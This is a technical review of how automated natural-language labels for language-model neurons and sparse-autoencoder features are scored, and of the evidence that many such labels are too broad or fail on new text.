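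More random passages would help, but a fair test would need a great many. If *n* is 0.1%, the test needs nearly 700 random passages for an even chance of including at least one counterexample, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs $3,600 with Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, using 3,000 passages each would cost about $108,000, and the passages for many of the labels would still include only a few counterexamples.

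Gao and colleagues considered precision too expensive to measure by simulation with GPT-4, so they measured it for much simpler explanations produced by a method called Neuron to Graph. This method takes text that activates a feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. A program can then check the resulting patterns against a corpus with little computation. The patterns can express "stop after don't" but not "references to legal disputes", so they can't replace most labels.

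Gao and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow. Features in larger dictionaries tend to be rarer and more specific, so a label can more easily name the right general category but miss the condition under which the feature activates.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a binary classifier that sorts text into activating and non-activating. They can simplify the task this way because most of what there is to predict about an SAE feature is whether it fires. They also object that simulation focuses on activating text, which makes up less than 0.01% of the relevant passages for a feature, when recognizing non-activating text seems more important. The simplification suits neurons less well, because they fire much more often and a weak activation can mean something different from a strong one.

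In detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages at a time and marks whether each passage fits the label. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 random inactive ones. The score is the share of passages marked correctly. When the two groups differ in size, researchers use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected.

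In detection, the scorer doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so a label can score well by describing the right kind of passage. A label that describes the token but not its context can score poorly if the token is common. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs are so common that the scorer couldn't use the label to pick out the right passages.

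The same label scored 0.9 on fuzzing. In this test, the scorer receives passages with certain tokens marked by double angle brackets and must judge whether all the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on the tokens that activate the feature in some passages and on the wrong tokens in others. For the wrongly marked passages, EleutherAI chose inactive tokens at random from activating text and marked about as many as in the correct ones. Once "is" is marked, the scorer can easily identify it as a linking verb, so a label that names the right tokens but leaves out the context can still score well.

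A label can score well on fuzzing even if it is vague about exactly where a feature fires. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked text, but for simulation it had to predict which parts of each address would activate the feature, and the label didn't specify them.

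A label's precision on the passages in a detection test can be very different from its precision on ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues say that detection measures both precision and recall because it includes inactive passages, but this applies only to the passages in the test. Suppose a feature fires in one passage out of a thousand, and a scorer using the label accepts every activating passage and 1% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.995, but in ordinary text it wrongly accepts about ten passages for every one it correctly accepts, so the label's precision is about 9%.

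Huang and colleagues' argument applies here too. If ordinary uses of "stop" occur in 0.1% of passages, 100 random passages have less than a 10% chance of including one. The label "the word stop" would then usually get a perfect detection score. It would also do well on fuzzing, because the correctly marked tokens are all "stop" and the incorrectly marked ones almost never are. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their appendix.

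### Surprisal and embedding scores

Two other scores don't ask the scorer for a verdict at all. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much the label helps it predict a passage. Paulo and colleagues compute

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where *x* is the passage, *z* is the label, and *z̃* is a stand-in label that reads "Various unrelated sentences". If the label is good, this difference should be larger for activating passages than for inactive ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a larger difference than a randomly chosen inactive one, a measure known as AUROC. Again, 0.5 is chance.

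Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the label's vector and the passage's vector measures their similarity. The score is again the AUROC, computed from similarity to the label instead of the difference in predictability. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the labels similar scores.

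Neither method requires the label to identify the active token, or the scorer to decide how much similarity is enough. Both give higher scores to labels that share a subject with the activating text, so they can score a label too low or too high. One label about conjunctions and logical operators let the simulator pick out "plus" in several sentences, for a simulation score of 0.73. Its embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about installation costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, had an embedding score of 0.74 but a simulation score of 0.04. Many of the activating passages did mention movement, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

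### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 labels. Separately, people rated 81 labels on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the label was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it accurately described the activations. The table gives rank correlations and the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for every method except embedding.

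| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

Fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores because both methods depend on identifying the active tokens. The simulation price applies only if the researcher can see the simulator's probabilities for the text in its prompt. Without them, the simulator must predict one token at a time, and the cost rises to $18,700.

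The human ratings test plausibility more than faithfulness, because people judged how well a label described particular passages. Agreement among the scores is weak evidence, because they usually all use randomly chosen inactive text. Chen adds that simple rules can do well on some fuzzing tests without using the label.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, because a gap between scores can show what is wrong with a label. For example, a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label names the right tokens but not the context. Comparing the two scores won't expose a problem with a label like "the word stop", which scores well on both.

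Harder inactive passages can expose labels that are too broad. EleutherAI replaced the randomly chosen inactive passages with ones that strongly activate the ten most similar features. Detection accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, so the labels did not distinguish a feature's text from that of its neighbours. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because similar features often fire on the same text and EleutherAI did not remove passages that also activated the original feature.

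## Testing GPT-4's neuron labels on newly written sentences

Ordinary text seldom includes the cases that would show a label to be too broad. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model write sentences to match each label, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the 1,700 or so with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the best labels by OpenAI's own measure. On average, a neuron failed to fire on more than a third of the sentences written to match its label.

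### How the test works

Huang and colleagues interpret each label as meaning that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that matches the label and on no others. They collected one set of sentences to look for matching strings that don't activate the neuron, which lower the label's precision, and another to look for non-matching strings that do, which lower its recall.

To find silent matches, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that match the label, and then for a sentence containing each one. For a label about words expressing "appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5's list included "grateful", "crucial" and "neglect", and its sentence for "neglect" was about physical health.

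To find activations that the label doesn't cover, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, kept the sentence around each, and asked GPT-3.5 which strings match the label. In one list of 20 strings, for the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 accepted "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" and rejected the other 15, including "phoenix", "grandchildren" and "narrow".

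GPT-3.5 makes mistakes on labels about spelling because it processes tokens and can't directly see their letters. For those labels, Huang and colleagues used a simple string-matching program instead. They also checked the data by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. They removed the invalid sentences and those whose match to the label was debatable, so errors in the data can't explain much of the result. When a string spans several tokens, the neuron only has to fire on one of them to count as active, which makes it a little less likely to be counted as silent on a match.

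Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, suggest that this mix of written and existing text may be the best way to use generated examples. A sentence written to mention a colour will mention one, but existing text may also mention colours, so a tester who treats all of it as non-matching will mislabel some of it. Huang and colleagues avoid this by having GPT-3.5 judge each corpus string.

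### Results

The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired each label with a randomly chosen neuron, the average F1 was 0.00. GPT-4's labels therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are far from accurate descriptions of when those neurons fire.

The precision figure is easier to interpret than the recall figure, which depends partly on how many non-matching strings the test includes. Suppose a neuron fires on 13 of the 20 strings that match its label. If the researchers add 13 non-matching strings on which it fires, the label's recall is 0.50, but if they add 26, it is 0.33. Huang and colleagues don't report how many they added, so a recall of 0.50 doesn't show that a label covers half of a neuron's activations in ordinary text.

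Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship, so a label that scores 0.9 may well be better than one that scores 0.1. But raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 would probably not yield more faithful labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the strongly activating passages in the simulation test, which make its score behave more like recall.

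### What the errors look like

The table shows four of the labels that Huang and colleagues use as examples. The last column describes text containing a string that activated the neuron but doesn't match the label.

| Label | Fired on a match | Silent on a match | Fired on something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| "days of the week" | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved" | a sentence about Philadelphia |
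| "years, specifically four-digit years" | "in Cuba in 1959" | "re-entry in 2003" | a sentence about improving a website |
| "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" | a sentence about mutual hostility |
| "color-related words" | "shades of violet and pink" | "shades of magenta" | a sentence about opening a bakery |

The neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires consistently on internet platforms, such as "Google" and "Facebook", when they follow the word "on". When it fails to fire on a day, that day doesn't follow "on". GPT-4's label seems to describe the kind of word that often follows "on" but not the position itself. Even "words that follow 'on'" wouldn't be an exact label, since the neuron fired on "every Wednesday".

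The examples for "most" suggest that the label omits something else. The neuron fired where the word means a majority but not where it forms a superlative. Two sentences can't establish this as a rule, but they show that the word alone isn't enough to make the neuron fire.

Some labels name the right subject but only one end of a scale. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact. The neuron's activations were similar for both versions, so it appears to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. Another neuron's label mentions the word "below", but the neuron also fires on "above". Huang and colleagues checked 100 labels for errors involving opposites and found them in at least 6.

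More often, the unexpected strings were unrelated to the label but shared a theme of their own, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron. A label might therefore correctly describe one of a neuron's several meanings. That could explain why the neuron fires on a word in a sentence about a bakery, but not why it fails to fire on "magenta", which falls within the meaning the label describes.

Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. They may leave out fewer of the conditions for firing, since a neuron that responds to a string of letters may not depend much on the surrounding sentence.

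### Groups of neurons

If several neurons share a concept, a label might describe the group better than it describes any one of them. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to a given label and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on their activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts that the string matches the label if the total is above zero. They trained the weights and the constant on additional sentences, and did the same for randomly chosen neurons.

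| Neurons used | F1 with similarly labelled neurons | F1 with random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

With 16 neurons, F1 reaches 0.73, but very little of that is due to the labels. Someone who wanted to detect mentions of colours could train a probe on 16 neurons with labels about colour, or on 16 random neurons, and get nearly the same result. Information about a concept appears to be spread so widely that a probe can recover much of it from a few randomly chosen neurons out of the thousands in a layer.

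Huang and colleagues take the shrinking difference as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Training also matters more as the group grows, because the probe has more weights to adjust. In either case, a high F1 for a group is poor evidence for its labels unless a random group does much worse. The absolute F1 can also mislead, because a probe that always predicted a match would score 0.67 if half of the test strings matched the label.

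### Weak activations and the cut-off at zero

GPT-4 wrote its labels from strongly activating excerpts only, and OpenAI claimed only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. But Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A defender of the labels could reply that Huang and colleagues tested a broader claim than OpenAI made.

This reply doesn't help with the labels' precision, which would stay at 0.64 or fall under a stricter cut-off. The same number of strings would match the labels, and no more of them would count as activating the neuron. For example, if "Thursday" doesn't activate the neuron at all, it won't meet a stricter cut-off either.

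A stricter cut-off could improve recall if the non-matching strings activate the neuron more weakly than the matching ones. The probe results suggest that this wouldn't help much. With a single neuron, the probe can do little more than choose a new cut-off, and it raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. The probe isn't trained directly to maximize F1, so a somewhat better cut-off may exist. But for the neuron labelled with small changes, no cut-off would separate small changes from large ones, because both produce similar activations.

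Zero is also a less arbitrary cut-off than it may seem. The nonlinear function in GPT-2's neurons is GELU, which *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives as

$$\sigma(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

Here *x* is the neuron's input and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Since this probability is always positive, the activation is above zero exactly when the input is. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that the inputs to GELU neurons in trained transformers are strongly skewed towards negative values, so most activations are not above zero. The F1 of 0.00 for random pairings also suggests this, because it is only possible if randomly chosen neurons almost never activate above zero on the matching strings.

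Weaker activations also aren't always safe to ignore. In Oikarinen and Weng's ablation study of an image classifier, the half of the images that activated a neuron least still accounted for about 23% of its total effect on the classifier's predictions. The share in GPT-2 could be quite different, but a label that covers only strong activations should at least be marked as such.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes linking each concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. The range is centred on the neuron's average activation for text about the concept, and its width depends on how much those activations vary. A label with a stated range would be a narrower claim that researchers could test. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons don't include ranges, so readers can't tell which activations they are meant to cover.

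### Written sentences and ordinary text

The precision of 0.64 applies to sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote for the test, and precision on ordinary text could be higher or lower. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the days of the week that follow the word "on" and 10% of those that don't. The label "days of the week" would have a precision of 0.30 on test sentences where a quarter of the days follow "on", and 0.70 on news reports where three quarters do. When a label omits a condition like this, its precision depends on how often the text meets that condition.

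GPT-3.5's lists also give each word equal weight, so "magenta" counts as much as "blue", which is far more common in ordinary text. If neurons respond more reliably to common words, the test understates precision. The test can also overstate precision. A language model asked to write sentences with the word "stop" might write "don't stop" unusually often, and a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" would then seem to fit the label "the word stop" better than it does.

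Each test sentence also stands alone, and some begin with the matching word, as in "Thursday is usually reserved", so GPT-2 has no earlier words to use as context. A neuron that responds to years only in historical articles would probably not activate on an isolated sentence containing "2003", even if it activated on most years in those articles.

Given these differences, some labels could still be useful for a limited purpose, such as browsing neurons on the kind of web text that GPT-4's excerpts came from. But the labels fail as general statements, because "days of the week" leaves out the preceding "on" and the news reports.

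### Typical neurons and newer models

Huang and colleagues tested only labels with high simulation scores, which probably makes GPT-4's labels look better than they are. Their results give no reason to trust the labels they left out.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-4's labels for 60 randomly chosen neurons, 20 from each of three layers of GPT-2 XL. For each label, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote ten passages that were meant to include the concept. They averaged the neuron's activation over each passage and compared these averages with those for 1,000 random passages from another collection. The score is the AUROC computed from the averages, so the test needs no cut-off for firing.

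The labels had an average AUROC of 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.73. Chance is 0.5, so typical labels do better than chance, but not by much. The method may score labels a little too low, because a neuron that fires strongly on a few words can have a low average over a long passage. It can also score them too high, since a label can do well while covering only one of a neuron's meanings.

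A more serious limit is that the test covered only GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Huang and colleagues caution against extending their results directly to new architectures. A stronger explainer with better examples might also write more accurate labels for the same neurons. That could justify the practice of labelling neurons, but it would not make the labels OpenAI published more accurate. Kopf and colleagues also tested another team's labels for 60 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer model, and got an average AUROC of 0.55 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64), so on this test those labels were not clearly better than chance.

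## Testing labels of sparse-autoencoder features on new inputs

A defender of automated labels could reply that neurons were the wrong thing to label because many are polysemantic, and that labels for SAE features should be more accurate on new text.

Templeton and colleagues found some support for this in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations on held-out text. The features scored significantly higher on average. Most features also did not simply duplicate a neuron, since for 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A high average score is not conclusive, though, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features that score well.

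In a second comparison, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text that activates a unit fits the unit's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Randomly chosen features again scored significantly higher than randomly chosen neurons. But the ratings only cover text that activates the unit, so they can't show when a label is too broad.

Templeton and colleagues also tested a few features on new inputs they wrote by hand. They settled on "errors in code" as the label for one feature, which fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, "rihgt" instead of "right". The feature also fires on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typos" would be too broad a label. "Typos in code" would be too narrow, because the feature also fires on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function. They suspected that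 other features cover some kinds of code error.

Another feature fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not when the same name belongs to a function that multiplies them, in a program that differs by a single symbol. These tests are informative because each input separates two candidate labels. But they are slow, and Templeton and colleagues ran them on features they had chosen as interesting. Later studies automate parts of the process and apply it to many more features.

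### Near misses

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on near misses, which are sentences that resemble a feature's activating examples but don't activate it. They found that near misses are more effective at proving labels wrong and expose biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad. They also propose a new method for writing labels.

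The feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" shows why the choice of inactive text matters. Suppose a detection test has equal numbers of active and inactive passages, 60% of the active passages contain "don't stop", and a scorer applies each label perfectly. The table gives the share of passages the scorer would judge correctly.

| Label | Inactive passages without "stop" | Inactive passages with an ordinary "stop" |
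|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With near misses, the broad label's score falls from perfect to chance, while the other two labels' scores don't change. EleutherAI found that the scores of real labels can fall almost as far when the test uses text that activates similar features.

A label's score on near misses doesn't depend on how common they are in ordinary text, so it doesn't estimate the label's precision there. If a corpus contains 100 uses of a word that activate a feature and 900 that don't, a label that covers all of them has a precision of 0.10. If only five uses don't activate the feature, the precision is 0.95. The label would score 0.50 on the near-miss test in both cases. The test is good at revealing that a label omits a condition, but measuring how much the omission matters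 also requires a representative sample of text.

The definition of "similar" affects which errors the test can find. Sentences on the same subject as the activating examples will show when a label covers too much of that subject. They may reveal little about a feature that depends on exact wording, since few of them will contain the relevant words.

### New text that resembles the activating examples

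A near miss may differ from the text that activates the feature in a way the label should have mentioned, or the feature may have failed to fire even though there was no relevant difference. Tian and colleagues studied the second possibility with a test that used no labels.

For each feature, they collected 15 snippets of text, each containing a token on which the feature fires and the ten tokens on each side of it. They gave the snippets to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

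They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well labels predict activations, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of such text would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could account for some of the 82. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are harder to attribute to chance.

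GPT-4.1 mini might also have written texts that didn't express the intended concept. To check, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 of the texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with real activating text and texts written for other features, without telling them which was which. The annotators rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating text. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

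This makes poor writing an unlikely explanation, but the features don't necessarily fire at random. A feature could follow a consistent rule that neither GPT-4.1 mini nor the annotators noticed, such as a particular way of splitting a word into tokens. Still, a label based on what people can see in the examples would often be wrong about these features.

The 6% figure is probably too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing with only ten tokens of context on each side. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Rare features and features that depend on a long context seem more likely to have misleading labels than those that remained.

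The final test uses no labels, but in early experiments Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the examples in GPT-4.1 mini's instructions. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this happened because the labels were sometimes vague or too general.

### The same sentence in another language or script

If a label is "Olympic athletes", a reader will probably assume that the feature fires on Olympic athletes in any language the model can read. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests this assumption with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from either alphabet to the other without loss, so the two versions have the same wording and meaning and differ only in their characters.

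Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary. Karne tested Gemma 3 27B and took the labels, written by Claude Sonnet, from Neuronpedia.

The test uses pairs of a feature and a sentence. A pair qualifies if the feature fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the sentence, and if its label describes a subject or meaning instead of, say, a spelling or a language. Because the English original and the Russian paraphrase have only their meaning in common, a feature that fires on both seems to be responding to meaning. For another version *c* of the same sentences, the miss rate is

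$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs in which the feature does not fire on version } c}{\text{all qualifying pairs}}$$

At layer 53 of the model's 62, for example, the feature failed to fire on the English paraphrase in about 100 of the 1,392 pairs, and on the Cyrillic Serbian version in about 480. The table gives the miss rates for all four layers for which Neuronpedia had labels.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian (Latin) | Serbian (Cyrillic) |
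|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is about four times the rate for the English paraphrase, and the rate for Serbian in Cyrillic script is 1.35 times the rate in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Both gaps are much smaller in earlier layers. At layer 16, the Serbian average is 1.4 times the English rate, and the two scripts show no clear difference. In all layers, the features missed at least 77% of unrelated sentences, so they respond to something that the versions of a sentence share.

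Karne treats the measured gap between Serbian and the other languages as an upper bound, because the selection of pairs favours English and Russian. Every feature in the test had already fired on the English original, and the English paraphrase is a rewording of that sentence. The Russian original is likewise a rewording of the Russian paraphrase. The selection had therefore removed most features that respond poorly to English or Russian, but not those that respond poorly to Serbian. This doesn't affect the comparison between Latin and Cyrillic, because neither Serbian version was used to select the pairs.

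A miss is also weaker evidence against a label than it might seem, because Karne counts a feature as active only if it fires on the last token of the sentence. In one example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but it could have fired on the word for "skier" and stopped firing before the end. Karne chose the last token because it distinguished related from unrelated sentences more clearly than combining all the tokens did. The test still treats the languages equally, but it measures whether a feature is still active at the end of a sentence, and few labels describe that.

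Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the concept it names was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that doesn't match its label. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of some prisoners. Firing on the English version contradicts the label, but not firing on the Cyrillic version doesn't. A large share of the misses are therefore evidence that features fire on text their labels leave out, not that they fail to fire on text their labels cover.

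The miss rates are lower for languages that probably had more training data. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. Russian accounts for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic. This fits the idea that features work best on the kinds of text most common in the training data, though three languages are too few to establish it.

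The cause seems to lie more in the features than in how the labels were written. At layer 53, labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the scripts (1.36), and so did the full set of features, including those whose labels don't describe content. The model may still have represented the meaning of the Cyrillic sentences, since a more general feature could have fired instead. Even so, someone who monitors a model with a single feature labelled "deception", and has only checked it in English, could miss deception in another script.

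### Cue words and "reasoning" features

Researchers also label features without using an explainer, by comparing activations on two collections of text and naming a feature after the difference between the collections. Several teams have identified "reasoning" features by looking for features that are more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also have a distinctive style, in which words such as "wait" and "let" are common.

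Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning features respond to the reasoning or to the style. They compared general web text with two sets of step-by-step solutions, one of them to hard mathematics problems. They scored each feature by Cohen's *d*, the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the highest scores as candidates.

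They then found the words and short phrases that activate each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Inserting them doesn't turn the text into reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning should barely react. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, depending on the combination.

That range includes weak effects (*d* as low as 0.2), and each candidate was classified by whichever way of inserting the words worked best. In the main results, between 29% and 75% of candidates showed at least a medium effect (*d* of 0.5 or more), and between 23% and 66% showed a large one (0.8 or more). Even a large *d* doesn't mean the feature became as active as it is on real solutions, because *d* compares the change with the usual variation in the feature's activation. The cue words explain part of what many candidates respond to, but this test alone doesn't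 show that they explain all of it.

For the candidates that hardly reacted, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples. It saw text that activates the feature, proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting, and wrote two kinds of text to test it:

- text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, which counted if it raised the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original solutions;
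- paraphrases of solutions that keep the reasoning but change the style, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given". One text used to illustrate the method, which begins with "Okay", is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine.

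Three counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a feature fires on all reasoning and nothing else. They don't measure how often the label "reasoning" would mislead someone on ordinary text, because Gemini searched specifically for failures and could make repeated attempts. The definition is also strict, so a feature that responded partly to reasoning and partly to style would fail. Ma, Liang and colleagues don't rule out that such features exist, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features.

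They also give a theoretical reason why a dictionary might contain features for cue words but none for reasoning. In their simplified model, the activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue of fixed size that always points in the same direction. The other varies from text to text, because there are many ways to write out the same argument, and it spreads a total size of *b* over *m* directions. The autoencoder pays a penalty of λ for each unit of activation. When the directions are perpendicular, this lowers every activation by λ/2 and removes those that were smaller than λ/2 to begin with. The expected share of the varying part that survives, measured by squared size, is at most

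$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If the cue and the varying part both have size 1 and λ is 0.4, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8. With 100 directions, each activation in the varying part has a typical size of 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, and at most about 5% of that part remains. With 400 directions, less than 0.01% remains. The calculation describes an idealised autoencoder and leaves out how real ones learn their directions, so it shows how the problem could arise but doesn't establish that this explains the results.

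### Wrong labels and features without a clean description

When a label for an SAE feature fails on new text, the problem may be the feature itself rather than the explainer. A neuron is part of the model, but an SAE feature is the product of a separate training process that can go wrong, as Tian and colleagues point out. A feature may have no short, accurate description.

The problem with the label "reasoning" seems to be mostly that it is the wrong label, because Gemini could describe what many of the features respond to. For some of them, "phrases that introduce a plan" would be a better label. The label "the word stop" is wrong in the same way, since adding the missing condition would correct it.

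Labels for other features are harder to correct, sometimes because of feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for mathematics and a specific one for algebra. When the algebra feature fires, the general one adds little, so training that favors few active features stops the general one from firing on algebra. Someone using the label "mathematics" would then wrongly expect the general feature to fire there. An accurate label would have to list every specific feature that replaces the general one, and nobody could apply it without knowing the rest of the dictionary.

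Tian and colleagues found that average feature sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, in all seven types of autoencoder they compared. Developers build larger dictionaries partly to get more specific features, so they may be reducing one source of misleading labels while increasing another.

Tests on artificial data suggest that autoencoders can also fail to learn the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on data built from known features, which let the researchers check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. If something similar happens in language models, many learned features may not match any concept the model uses, and even a carefully written label that names such a concept will be wrong.

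It is hard to tell how much of the problem comes from the features and how much from the labels. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts wrote labels using Neuronpedia, which let them test their own text and steer the model. Their labels scored 58%, compared with 84% for EleutherAI's standard software and 82% for an AI agent. The paper takes this as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores. But the experts' low score could also reflect the scoring method. An expert who finds that a feature fires only under a narrow condition may write a more faithful label without scoring higher, because tests that use random text on which the feature is inactive seldom penalise a broad label.

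Tian and colleagues' method is a practical way to tell the two apart. If a feature fires reliably on new text that resembles its examples but not on text that fits its label, the label is probably at fault and someone can rewrite it. If the feature often fails to fire even on text that people can't distinguish from its examples, a new label is unlikely to help much. Such a feature can still be useful when it does fire. For example, if a feature for harmful requests fires on one in five harmful requests and almost nothing else, its activation is good evidence that a request is harmful, though its failure to fire is very weak evidence that a request is harmless.

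## High scores that do not depend on a correct label

A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have scored lower, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the label "the word stop" can get a perfect simulation score for a feature that fires on only one in ten uses of the word. Researchers have tested how widespread the problem is by deliberately damaging correct labels, replacing the scorer with rules that don't use the label, and scoring labels for features with random parts. They have also repeated the scoring to see whether a feature gets a similar result each time.

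### Removing and adding matches

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a list with one entry per input, which is 1 if the input matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. They start from a correct label and alter its list in two ways:

- in the missing labels test, they turn a random half of the 1s into 0s, which makes the label too narrow;
- in the extra labels test, they turn random 0s into 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, which makes the label too broad.

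A sound metric should give the altered label a lower score in both tests. The table shows the scores for a unit that fires on one input in 1,000 and a label that is perfect before it is altered. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both match the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Metric | Correct label | Half the matches removed | As many false matches added |
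|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
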